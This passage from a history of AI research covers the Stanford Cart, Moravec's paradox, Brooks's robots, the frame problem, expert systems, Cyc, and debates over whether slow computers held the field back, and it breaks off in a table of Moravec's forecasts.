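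The Stanford Cart took 10 to 15 minutes to move each metre and about five hours to finish a 20-metre course. Its program used roughly a third of this time to turn pictures into numbers, a third to find and match spots, and a third to update its map and plan. The equipment often spoiled pictures, so the program captured 30 raw images to make one good one, which was slow. The computer did a million calculations a second, a thousandth of the speed of a 2002 personal computer, according to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Stanford Cart in 1979*. The Cart was the state of the art, but it made a serious mistake every few tens of metres.

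Some of the mistakes came from the camera. Outdoors, white cardboard obstacles were so bright in the sun that the camera adjusted itself until the background looked almost black. Other mistakes happened because the computer was so slow that shadows moved by up to half a metre between stops, and the program often used their edges as points to follow.

But the camera often supplied information that the program failed to use. Moravec found that in every collision, the program had correctly measured the distance to several spots on the obstacle, then discarded those spots because it could not match them with the pictures from the next stop. When he changed how the program checked its matches and reran it on the pictures from an outdoor run that had gone badly, almost all the errors in its estimate of the Cart's position disappeared. The pictures were the same both times, so those errors came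 from the processing.

### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to get computers to show "adult level performance on intelligence tests or playing checkers", but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

His explanation was that natural selection has improved perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. People find seeing easy because they inherit excellent machinery for it, including, by his estimate, a tenth of the brain's neurons. They are not very good at abstract thought, which is why they find it difficult and why a machine can compete with them without being very good at it either.

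Minsky offered a reason why researchers had expected reasoning to be harder than seeing. "In general, we're least aware of what our minds do best," he wrote in 1986. Programmers can write rules for a proof because logicians can describe its steps, but nobody can describe how they recognise a cup.

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1990) supported the evolutionary argument with dates. He put the first single-celled life at 3.5 billion years ago, the first vertebrates at about 550 million years ago, and writing at less than 5,000 years ago. He concluded that language and reasoning are "rather simple" once a creature can move around and sense its surroundings well enough to survive. He considered the opposite explanation, that progress sped up because symbols were the key invention, in which case AI researchers could start with symbols and skip the rest. He rejected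 it because robots that used symbols performed worse than his own.

The dates are weaker evidence than Brooks thought. Evolution did not spend three billion years selecting for reasoning, and a skill may also appear late because it is hard to evolve. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) points out that basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. He thinks evolution will have optimised a skill heavily only if it is both old and very valuable for survival. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Erdil also suggests that people judge a task easy when everyone does it about equally well. Almost everyone can pick up a cup, but few people are good at mathematical research, so research looks harder even if it would be easier to automate.

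### Whether the paradox is a law

Even before Moravec's book, Newell had written in a 1983 history of AI that it was a myth that higher reasoning was relatively easy to automate and that abilities people share with animals were very difficult.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, makes a more detailed case in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay of January 2026. He argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks and compare how hard each is for people and for computers. Researchers instead remember the tasks that interest them, which mostly come from two of the four possible groups:

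| | Easy for computers | Hard for computers |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Playing tic-tac-toe, judging how bright an image is | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices |

Programmers solve thousands of tasks like tic-tac-toe without anyone writing about it. Few serious researchers try to predict stock prices, because they don't expect to succeed. If we leave out both kinds of task, the rest will seem to show that whatever is easy for people is hard for computers.

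This is a good objection to the paradox as a general law, and the history of computer vision supports it. Recognising objects in pictures was one of the standard examples of the paradox until around 2012, when deep learning made object recognition much more accurate. Anyone who used the paradox in 2010 to predict that the task would stay hard would soon have been wrong.

But whatever a fair sample of tasks would show, people in the field badly misjudged how hard vision would be. They did not choose it for its difficulty. Papert had expected his group's program to recognize cups by the end of a summer.

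Narayanan also doubts that reasoning was ever easy. The programs Moravec had in mind worked with a few blocks or a game board and a complete set of rules. Reasoning in open-ended situations needs common sense, which the paradox's supporters usually count as hard for computers. Moravec himself had grouped common-sense reasoning with perception in 1983. So the early results support the narrower conclusion that computers did well when people had reduced a problem to a few symbols and exact rules.

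That conclusion can also be explained without evolution. The view that computers were already fast enough and lacked only the right ideas "can seem plausible for reasoning, but it is preposterous for sensing", Moravec wrote in a later essay. A chess program can store a position as the contents of 64 squares, while eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data every second. A program may have to weigh thousands or millions of hypotheses to interpret a small part of that data. Moravec estimated the computing power needed from the work done by the retina. The Cart's computer would have needed two seconds to do one calculation on each of the two million pixels in a modern high-definition image, so he was clearly right about the computers of the 1970s. But even with a faster computer, the Cart's program would have needed a way to choose which matches to keep.

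### Brooks's robots

Brooks thought that robots spent too much effort describing the world. Most sensed their surroundings, built a model, planned a route through it and followed the plan. Gat (1998) explains in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that the world could change while a robot was still planning, and that after one wrong turn the robot would continue with a plan that no longer fitted. Researchers had to chase their robots to press the emergency stop.

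In February 1985, Brooks still planned to use a three-dimensional model of the world and explicit maps (*A Mobile Robot Project*). *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986) described a different design, the subsumption architecture. Each of its layers connects sensors to motors and produces its own behaviour. A higher layer can block or replace signals in a lower one, but the lower layers keep running. Brooks planned eight levels of competence, starting with avoiding contact with objects, then wandering, exploring and building a map. The top levels included planning changes to the world and reasoning about how objects behave.

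His first robot, Allen, had three layers and used sonar, which measures distance by timing echoes. The lowest layer treated each echo as a push away from the object that reflected it, and Allen moved in the direction of the sum of the pushes. Each push weakened with the square of the distance, so an object pushed four times as hard at one metre as at two. With only this layer running, Allen would sit in the middle of a room until somebody approached and then scurry away. The next layer generated a random direction every ten seconds or so and added it to the pushes, so Allen wandered without hitting anything. The top layer searched for distant places and steered Allen towards them.

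Two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, were even simpler. Each had four sensors that reported only whether something was near, and its whole program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. One layer of the program drew the car toward moving objects, and another stopped it from hitting them. Together they made the car follow things at a short distance, although nobody had written a rule for following.

Brooks summed up his approach as "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot should look again instead of relying on a stored description. This worked well for moving around. Gat recalls that Brooks's robots were moving quickly around the laboratory while robots of the older kind were still planning.

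Part of this success came from the choice of sensors. Sonar measures distance directly, whereas the Cart had to calculate it from nine pictures. But an echo reveals very little about what an object is. A robot can avoid a cup if it knows only that something is there, but it has to tell the cup from the jug to fetch it.

Brooks's group attempted such a task with Herbert, a robot designed to find and collect soda cans in offices. It had 24 small processors, 30 infrared sensors and an arm. Gat thought it was impressive but very unreliable, and knew of no record of it completing the whole task without a fault. By 1998 no other robot built purely on Brooks's design had matched it.

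Gat gives two main reasons why the approach stopped improving. One is that higher layers interfered with the inner workings of lower ones, so a small change at the bottom could force engineers to redesign everything above it. The other is the lack of memory. Brooks had avoided the problem of outdated models by relying more heavily on sensors. But if sonar hits a smooth wall at an angle, the sound can bounce away, and the sensor misses the wall. A robot that remembers the wall can assume it is still there, but one that relies only on current readings may drive into it. Such a robot also can't look for a cup that it saw someone put in a cupboard.

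Later robots brought back some of what Brooks had removed. Tooth, a small robot completed in 1989, collected foam coffee cups and took them to a light. It did this in dozens of trials without failing. Its higher layers guided the lower ones instead of overriding them. But it could do a different task only if someone rewrote its program, so it was no closer to general intelligence. Several groups then combined fast reactions with a slow planner and a third component that chose which reactions to use. Brooks wrote in 1990 that neither his approach nor the traditional one seemed close to human-level intelligence.

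### Sensory input and initial structure

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) considered how to build a very capable machine by imitating the way the brain learns. He thought it would need powerful hardware, suitable learning rules, a good initial network structure and a rich flow of sensory input. Video cameras, microphones and touch sensors could supply the input, which he described as "easily provided even with present technology". Robot limbs and a speaker would let the machine act on its surroundings.

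Bostrom called the initial structure "a more serious problem". A baby's brain already has structure at birth, and neuroscientists could not say how much of it a machine would need. Bostrom saw a risk that every mental ability depends on its own complicated inherited design, though he thought the evidence was against this. Erdil gives another reason to doubt it. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, while he estimates that the brain's connections hold about 100 terabytes. Genes therefore cannot specify each connection, and people must learn most of the detail. The inherited part may be compact, but it could still be hard to discover.

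The experience with cameras supports Bostrom's judgment. People could understand pictures that the programs of the 1960s could not interpret, and Moravec reduced the Cart's errors without taking new pictures. Bostrom also listed touch sensors, but the case for them is weaker. Neither the Cart nor Allen handled objects, so their results don't show whether the touch sensors of the time were good enough.

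## The attempt to write down common sense, 1969 to 2000

Search programs needed knowledge about their subjects to choose good steps, and vision programs needed it to interpret pictures. Many researchers concluded that machines could already reason well enough and mainly lacked knowledge. They set out to write that knowledge down, and the hardest part was common sense.

### The frame problem

Suppose a robot is in a house with a red cup. A programmer gives the robot two rules in formal logic: an object has a new colour after someone paints it, and a new position after someone moves it. The robot paints the cup blue, then carries it to the garden. It can prove that the cup is in the garden, but not that the cup is still blue, because the robot has no rule that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged.

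In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described and named the frame problem, which is that a program must be told what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. They ran into it while trying to prove that one person could telephone another. The proof failed until they added a statement that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

The obvious remedy is to write a statement, called a frame axiom, for every property that an action doesn't change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, M actions and N properties need almost M × N of these axioms, because most actions change very little. If there are 50 actions and 1,000 properties, and each action changes five properties, the programmer has to write 49,750 axioms. Each further action adds another 995.

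People manage with one rule of thumb, that things stay as they are unless something changes them. Classical logic can't express this rule, because new information never cancels a conclusion in it. If the robot has proved that the cup stays blue when moved, the proof still stands after the robot learns that it is about to move the cup into a pot of red paint.

Researchers therefore developed logics in which a program can withdraw a conclusion. In 1987, Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed that these logics could allow the wrong conclusion even in a very simple story, now called the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man. We expect the gun to stay loaded and the man to die. But a program that assumes as few changes as possible can also conclude that the gun somehow became unloaded during the wait and the man survived. After the gun is loaded, each version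 contains one change, either the man's death or the unloading, so minimizing changes doesn't favor the sensible version.

Later solutions avoid this. In Raymond Reiter's solution, the programmer writes one statement for each fact: the fact is true after an action if the action made it true, or if it was already true and the action didn't make it false. A thousand facts need about a thousand statements instead of 50,000. The method assumes the programmer knows every action that can affect each fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved".

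### Deciding what is relevant

Philosophers saw a wider problem that these solutions leave open. When a robot takes a teacup from a cupboard, the cup's position changes and the room temperature doesn't. If there is a spoon in the cup, the spoon moves too. A robot with millions of stored facts cannot check them all after every movement, so most symbolic AI programs updated only the facts their programmers expected an action to change, and could easily lose track of the spoon.

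Which facts matter depends on the task. It matters that the robot can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or that the shelf where the cup stood is now clear if it is cleaning the cupboard. A programmer could write rules for what is relevant in each situation, but the program would need more rules to recognise the situation. Dreyfus thought the program would always need further rules. The philosopher Jerry Fodor considered the problem a fundamental barrier to explaining thought as computation, because almost any fact could be relevant to almost any other.

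McDermott replied that people also overlook consequences, so a machine doesn't have to find them all. He was right, but people usually choose well which few facts to think about, and nobody had written rules that did this outside a small domain. Fast search doesn't solve the problem of choosing either. A search engine can instantly find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but someone has to think of searching for both.

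McCarthy identified a related difficulty, the qualification problem, in listing all the conditions an action needs to work. To cross a river in a rowboat, you need unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other, a boat that doesn't leak and a river that isn't frozen, and anyone can think of more conditions. A logic with default assumptions lets a program suppose that the boat will work unless there is evidence to the contrary. The program still needs a way to determine which evidence to look for, and to recognise that evidence, such as ice, in a camera image.

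### Expert systems

One way to limit the facts that could matter is to build a program for a single speciality. Such programs, called expert systems, apply rules that their builders have collected from specialists. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics for serious infections, had about 500 rules. Under one rule, if a bacterium is round, grows in chains and keeps the purple dye used in a standard laboratory test, there is evidence of strength 0.7 that it is a streptococcus.

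Like the Logic Theorist, MYCIN worked backwards. To identify a bacterium, it found the rules that could identify one and checked whether their conditions held, using other rules or asking the doctor. If two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths a and b, their combined strength was a + b(1 − a), so 0.7 and 0.4 gave 0.82.

In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues reported a test of MYCIN on ten cases of meningitis. Eight outside specialists rated treatments without knowing whether a person or MYCIN had recommended them. They judged 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, while the scores of five specialists on Stanford's faculty ranged from 42.5% to 62.5%. The sample was small, but the result was impressive for a program with a few hundred rules. Even so, doctors never used MYCIN routinely.

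MYCIN could also fail in ways that no doctor would. McCarthy pointed out in 1983 that for a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestine, it would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of diarrhoea first. MYCIN had rules about bacteria and drugs, but nothing in it represented the need to keep the patient alive during treatment.

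Researchers call such systems brittle because they work well on the cases their builders had in mind but fail badly on others, usually without warning. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a paper from the team behind the knowledge base Cyc, gives the example of an expert system for skin diseases. Its rules are useless outside medicine, and it doesn't even include the fact that inanimate objects don't get diseases.

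*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) argues that the specialists who supplied the rules relied on common sense they did not know they were using, so it never got into the programs. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had made the general point in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), writing that "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example is that we can recognise a face among thousands but usually can't explain how.

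Some of the knowledge that expert systems lacked was merely too obvious to mention. A doctor doesn't say that a dead patient needs no antibiotics, but she could if someone asked. With enough patience, people might write such facts down, but interviews will not produce rules for skills that nobody can describe.

### The Fifth Generation and the second AI winter

In the early 1980s, governments and companies invested heavily in expert systems and related work. Japan began its Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build a new kind of computer designed around ambitious AI abilities. The United States responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, a large government funding programme. Mitchell writes that both efforts, like expert systems, proved brittle and lacked generality, and that the decade's hopes had collapsed by the end of the 1980s.

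McDermott warned in 1984 that if expectations were too high, funding could disappear and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. The second AI winter began about five years later. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, she was advised to leave "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. Neural networks, which learn from examples, had also failed to scale up to complex problems, so the winter was not clear evidence for or against the view that written knowledge was what machines lacked.

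### The plan for Cyc

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist, concluded from the brittleness of expert systems that they needed far more knowledge. In 1984, at a research company in Austin, Texas, he began Cyc, a project to write down the common sense that almost everyone has. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, argued that programs could not learn well because they had too little knowledge to begin with. People understand something new by relating it to something they already know, so each new fact should be easier to add to a program with a large enough stock of knowledge.

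The team worked through short encyclopedia articles. They encoded what each article stated, then what its writer had assumed readers would know. Readers of an article on coke, the fuel, need to know that half a piece of coke is still coke, and that people run an industrial process because its products are worth more than its ingredients. McCarthy gave a shorter example: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." To understand this, a reader must know that Wellington was still alive, that he heard the news, and that the deaths of famous people are widely reported, especially to their old enemies.

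Even a simple statement could take a lot of work. The team found six possible meanings in the statement that grebes, a kind of water bird, have small wings. The wings might, for example, be small in absolute terms, for a water bird, or compared with the rest of the grebe's body. The intended meaning was that grebes have smaller wings for their body size than other water birds.

Lenat and colleagues estimated that a one-volume encyclopedia has about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long, and that one person could enter a paragraph a day. At 200 working days a year, the work would take one person 150 years, or a team of 15 about a decade. In 1985 each article required dozens of new common-sense entries. The team expected this number to fall to about one for every ten articles after the first few thousand, because most of the background would already be in Cyc. They also planned to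 connect Cyc to a program that understood language, so that it might read some of the remaining articles itself.

The plan left out perceptual knowledge, such as what scenes look like. Cyc could contain the fact that cups hold liquid, but nothing that would help a robot find a cup in a picture.

### A million statements by hand

Ten years later, Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that the project had taken 100 person-years of work. The team had entered about a million statements by hand, using about 100,000 basic concepts. Typical statements were that you have to be awake to eat, and that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts.

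Few of these are always true. For example, a surgeon can see a patient's heart, and nobody can see a nose in total darkness. The team therefore assigned each statement to one or more contexts, such as a business meeting or a camping trip, each with its own assumptions. At first they also gave each statement a certainty number, as in MYCIN. This became unmanageable with dozens of people making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, so they switched to comparisons such as "statement A is less likely than statement B".

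General rules spared the Cyc team from entering many facts one by one. Cyc had about a thousand occupations, which make nearly 500,000 pairs. The team entered one rule that different occupations are usually unrelated, along with about a thousand statements such as "surgeons are doctors", instead of entering separately that surgeons are rarely masons and doctors are rarely plumbers. Cyc was so slow to build because people had to think of each general rule, find its exceptions and express it precisely, not because of the combinatorial explosion.

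Lenat had always regarded entering knowledge by hand as a first stage. He expected a million statements to be enough for Cyc to start gathering knowledge by reading and learning in the mid-1990s. In 1995 he wrote that the project was approaching this transition and that his hopes for the next ten years were "very high". He had prototypes that used common sense to check data, for example by detecting a personnel record in which an employee was hired before being born.

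Cyc found some commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic, a hospital group, to find suitable patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type a request in ordinary English, and the system was meant to explain the logic behind each choice. But developers first had to add medical information and build a new interface, so the system was closer to an ordinary expert system than to a machine that taught itself medicine.

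After Lenat died in 2023, Wolfram (2023) called Cyc "a magnificent experiment" in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, though he had never managed to use it himself. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes Yuxi Liu, who studied the project's archives and concluded that Cyc had failed as an attempt to build AGI. The breakthrough that Lenat repeatedly predicted never came. Cyc grew to about 30 million statements and cost $200 million, or about $7 per statement. The work took 2,000 person-years, 13 times what the 1985 plan had allowed for the encyclopedia.

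### Hard to acquire, or hard to enter by hand

Lenat was right that machines needed a great deal of everyday knowledge. He gave the example of two sentences: "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence" and "The police arrested the demonstrators because they advocated violence". The grammar is the same, but "they" means the police in the first and the demonstrators in the second. A program needs to know something about police and demonstrators to work out whom "they" refers to.

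His view of how machines could get this knowledge has held up less well. He wrote in 1995 that statistics about which words occur together do not settle such questions, and that building a large stock of knowledge by hand was the only way to start. Large language models have since passed many common-sense tests after training mainly on text, without anyone entering the facts one by one. The work that went into Cyc shows that everyday knowledge is hard to enter by hand, but it does not rule out machines acquiring it another way.

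Slow typing doesn't fully explain why Cyc failed. The team eventually entered about 30 times as many statements as Lenat had thought necessary for learning to take off, and it still didn't. This is evidence against his claim that it was mainly a lack of facts that stopped machines from learning. Perhaps 30 million statements were still too few, but Cyc may also have lacked a good learning method or a way to select the relevant facts. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* argues that a store of common sense needs a mechanism for applying it to real problems.

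We can't tell how much each of these contributed, because Cyc's developers did not test it on public benchmarks as it grew. Scores at one million, ten million and 30 million statements would have shown whether more facts were still making it more capable. Lenat's team could not have trained a large language model instead in 1984, because far less text was in digital form and computers were much too slow.

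## Whether computers were simply too slow, 1974 to 2012

In the 1970s, the standard view in AI was that computers were already fast enough. John McCarthy wrote in many essays that existing machines were sufficient for human-level intelligence and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly estimating that these would take "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins", as Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. Moravec, who was McCarthy's student at Stanford, had become convinced through his work on computer vision that the machines were far too slow even for seeing, let alone for everything else a brain does.

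### McCarthy and Moravec in 1976

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, estimated that the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, was about a million times less powerful than a human brain. One of his calculations was based on vision. The PDP-10 took about 160 seconds to apply one simple operation, such as subtracting the local average brightness, to every point of a million-point picture. He estimated that the human visual system applies a thousand such operations to each of ten pictures a second, which made the computer 1.6 million times too slow (10,000 × 160). He reduced this to 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture. A second calculation, based on how often neurons can switch on and off, gave about a million.

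He compared AI to early aviation. Birds had shown that flight was possible, but inventors with weak engines had to look for extremely efficient wings, whereas even a shingle will fly with a strong enough engine. He thought researchers with slow computers were similarly wasting their effort looking for clever shortcuts that might not exist. With fast computers, they could try crude methods, see which worked and improve them.

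McCarthy replied in a page of notes, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power. He also calculated from Moravec's figures that if full vision takes a thousand operations of 160 seconds each, the PDP-10 could completely process one picture in just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and a newer machine would need only about nine hours. If speed were the only obstacle, someone should have been able to show a program that understood a picture after running overnight, but no one could.

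This is a good argument against Moravec's claim, which McCarthy called "simply false", that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems. It is weaker against the claim that slow computers delayed the discovery of solutions. A researcher who waits two days for each picture can test fewer than 200 a year, which is very few for comparing methods and far too few for training a program on examples. McCarthy partly accepted this, writing that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's million-fold increase, so the two men disagreed less than the joke about Einstein suggests.

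In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), McCarthy still thought that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He argued that when a program needs an enormous amount of computation to do what people do, its designers don't understand how to do the task efficiently. Chess programs didn't impress him for this reason, and he compared computer chess to geneticists breeding fruit flies for racing instead of studying inheritance. But a field can reach its goal without that understanding. Deep Blue's designers used computation instead, and the program still beat Kasparov.

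### The retina calculation

Moravec's best-known estimate of the brain's computing power comes from *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998). It uses the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood what the retina does and programmers had written robot vision programs that do something similar. The calculation has four steps:

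1. The retina sends the brain about a million signals, each reporting an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and it does this about ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 instructions a second. This is a billion, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
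4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

A television camera could already supply the images, but just the first stage of interpreting them required 1,000 MIPS. The AI computers of the 1970s and 1980s had about 1 MIPS.

The last step is the weakest because it assumes that a cubic millimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic millimetre of retina. The ratio of brain volume to retina volume is also rough. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which implies only that the brain is more than 30,000 times larger.

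The estimate also allows only about 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, which Moravec admitted is probably too few to simulate a neuron. He was assuming efficient programs that reproduce what groups of a thousand neurons do together, without imitating each cell. Writing such programs requires knowing what those groups do, so his estimate depends on some of the ideas that McCarthy thought were missing.

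Moravec used Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue examined 200 million chess positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would have to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess, which is a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why he and Deep Blue were so evenly matched. But nobody had measured what fraction of Kasparov's brain was useful for chess. A tenth or a hundredth would have sounded equally plausible, so the check can't confirm the estimate to better than a factor of ten or so.

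### Other estimates of the brain's computing power

Bostrom estimated the brain's computing power from its synapses, the junctions between neurons. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal to get roughly 10^17 operations a second. He considered this close to an upper limit because the brain seems to be very redundant. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise.

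*Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), published in the same journal as Moravec's article, contains objections and his replies. Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina was typical, because it is flat, highly optimised and very regular, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might do much more computing. He also compared numbers of neurons instead of volumes. The brain has 10^11 to 10^12 neurons and the retina 10^8, so the brain is only 1,000 to 10,000 times larger by this measure. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's estimate might be ten to a hundred times too small. But multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by 1,000 to 10,000 gives 1 million to 10 million MIPS, which is ten to a hundred times less than Moravec's figure. Moravec himself had scaled by neurons in the 1980s and got 10 million MIPS.

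A separate calculation by Sandberg supports a higher figure. He divided the cortex into about 10^8 columns of roughly 100 neurons and assumed that each column connects to 1% of the others, which makes 10^14 links. If each link carries 100 signals a second and each signal takes one instruction, the total is 10^16 instructions a second.

Moravec defended volume as a better measure than neuron count. Evolution can produce two small neurons or one large one with the same energy and material, and one neuron with 10,000 synapses may do the work of many smaller ones. He agreed that the retina might be atypical but could not tell in which direction. Because the retina has to be thin and transparent, it may have evolved to fit more computing into the same volume than other tissue, or it may have evolved a worse design.

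Another commentator, Paul Hughes, said that tiny tubes inside neurons might also compute, which would raise the requirement at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that he had started with what the whole retina accomplishes, which is the main advantage of his method. His estimate therefore already includes whatever goes on inside the retina's cells, unless the retina produces some result that nobody has noticed.

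| Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Retina, scaled by number of neurons (Moravec, 1980s) | 10^13 |
| Retina, scaled by volume (Moravec, 1998) | 10^14 |
| Signals between cortical columns (Sandberg) | 10^16 |
| Signals at synapses (Bostrom) | 10^17 |
| Detailed simulation of each neuron (Bostrom, 2005 postscript) | 2 × 10^19 |

The estimates differ by a factor of two million, but this affects forecasts less than it might seem. Computers were doubling in speed every 12 to 18 months in the late 1990s, and at that rate a thousandfold difference between estimates moves the forecast date by only 10 to 15 years.

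### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec used these numbers to explain why AI had disappointed people. Computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful from 1960 to 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS, which he considered enough to match an insect. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) attributes this to shrinking budgets. An AI laboratory could use a $10 million computer in the mid-1960s, but it had a $1 million machine in the 1970s, a $100,000 one in the early 1980s and a $10,000 workstation in the late 1980s. Each machine was about as fast as the one before. There were many more researchers, but each had the same small amount of computing.

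From about 1990, budgets per researcher stopped falling and the computing power available to AI programs began to rise, reaching about 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Over the same years, programs began to read most printed text, take dictation from unfamiliar speakers and drive cars long distances on roads. Moravec ranked vision tasks by the power they needed, from 1 MIPS for following a white line to 10 for a grey patch and 100 for a road. He expected 10,000 MIPS to be enough to find objects in a cluttered bin. Programs could already do this in about an hour on a 10-MIPS machine, the kind of slow demonstration McCarthy had asked for in 1976.

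Another example is a theorem-proving program that in 1996 proved an algebra conjecture mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. At 1 MIPS the run would have taken almost five years.

Faster computers also changed how people wrote programs. At 1 MIPS, the best vision programs were tuned by hand. At 100 MIPS, a program could weigh many hypotheses using many adjustable numbers, and learning from examples set those numbers better than programmers could. The improvement of the 1990s therefore came from both more computing and a different method, and we can't tell from the dates alone how much each contributed. Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods that take advantage of more computing work best in the long run.

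### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson questioned Moravec's argument, asking whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the fastest one available to any AI researcher. If it depended on the typical computer, the field could speed up by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it depended on the fastest, Moravec had to show that nobody in AI had a fast machine before 1990, and Hanson believed that some researchers did.

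Hanson's other objection was to Moravec's choice of fields. Chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting had improved along with hardware, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they already knew the fields were limited by computing power. They had gone into areas they thought were limited by knowledge, as Lenat did with Cyc. Hanson saw no reason to expect progress in those areas to follow the speed of computers.

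Moravec answered that AI researchers had almost never had supercomputers. The few that existed were used mostly to design nuclear weapons or break codes, and even the national weather service had to use cheaper machines. A few laboratories got a Connection Machine, which linked thousands of small processors, but the processors exchanged data slowly. In 1992 Moravec tried half a dozen ways of running a robot mapping program on one and never got more than about 40 MIPS, as much as two of his desktop workstations. Confiscating the computers of 99% of AI sites and giving them to the other 1% would have left each of those sites with 100 times as much computing, which he counted as a lead of about seven years, but he thought the political reaction would have cut funding by 90%.

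He said that Newell, Simon and McCarthy had made a "giant mistake" in trying to get full intelligence by copying only the conscious surface of thought. He thought most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge.

Hanson objected that if 1% of researchers kept 10% of the funding, each would have ten times as much as before, so by Moravec's logic even that disaster would speed up progress. He also asked whether Moravec accepted that hardware might not limit the pace of acquiring all that knowledge. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers, but he maintained that computing power was the limit under the conditions of the time. He didn't directly answer the question about knowledge, but he said larger systems would need much more experimentation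 and data gathering than anyone had yet attempted, which partly supports Hanson's position.

A few days later Moravec sent a simple model. It assumed that a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and that a computer costs the same and has 100 MIPS in the first year. It also assumed that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every year, and that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, which takes 20 doublings to reach. Moravec then kept total spending on computers at $100 million a year and varied the number of researchers sharing it. The last column below multiplies his number of researchers by his number of years.

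| Researchers | Computing for each | Year the hardware is ready | Total researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 × baseline | 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 2 × baseline | 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | 8 × baseline | 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | 100 × baseline | 14 | 140 |

Firing 99% of the researchers would make the hardware available only six years sooner and leave less than 1% of the labour to write the programs. Moravec did not believe that ten people could do enough trial and error in 14 years, because many discoveries depend on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". This is a sensible answer to Hanson's proposal, but it weakens the claim that hardware determines the pace of progress, because if ten people with enough hardware would still fail for lack of discoveries, then discoveries are a separate requirement.

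Hanson replied that the model left out the most important part, which is how the rate of discovery depends on the number of researchers and the power of their computers. If adding people never made each of them less productive, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap enough, then hire millions of people at once. Nobody had the data to measure this relationship, so the exchange ended without settling how much research gains from faster computers.

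Włodzisław Duch, another commentator, pointed out that Japan's Fifth Generation project had also advertised its machines' speed, in logical inferences per second, and had produced little. He thought speed was only one of the necessary conditions. Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only about 1,000 times smaller than a human's, while AI's computers had been about 100 million times too weak by his estimate. The comparison makes it very plausible that the early machines were too weak, but it doesn't show that more powerful ones would have been enough.

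### How Moravec's date moved

Moravec's forecasts changed considerably between 1974 and 2004, and so did the hardware he was predicting:

| Forecast made | Operations per second | How people would get them | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A project on the scale of the Apollo programme | About 1984 |
| 1976 | 10^12 | Small processors costing $1 million in total | About 1986 |
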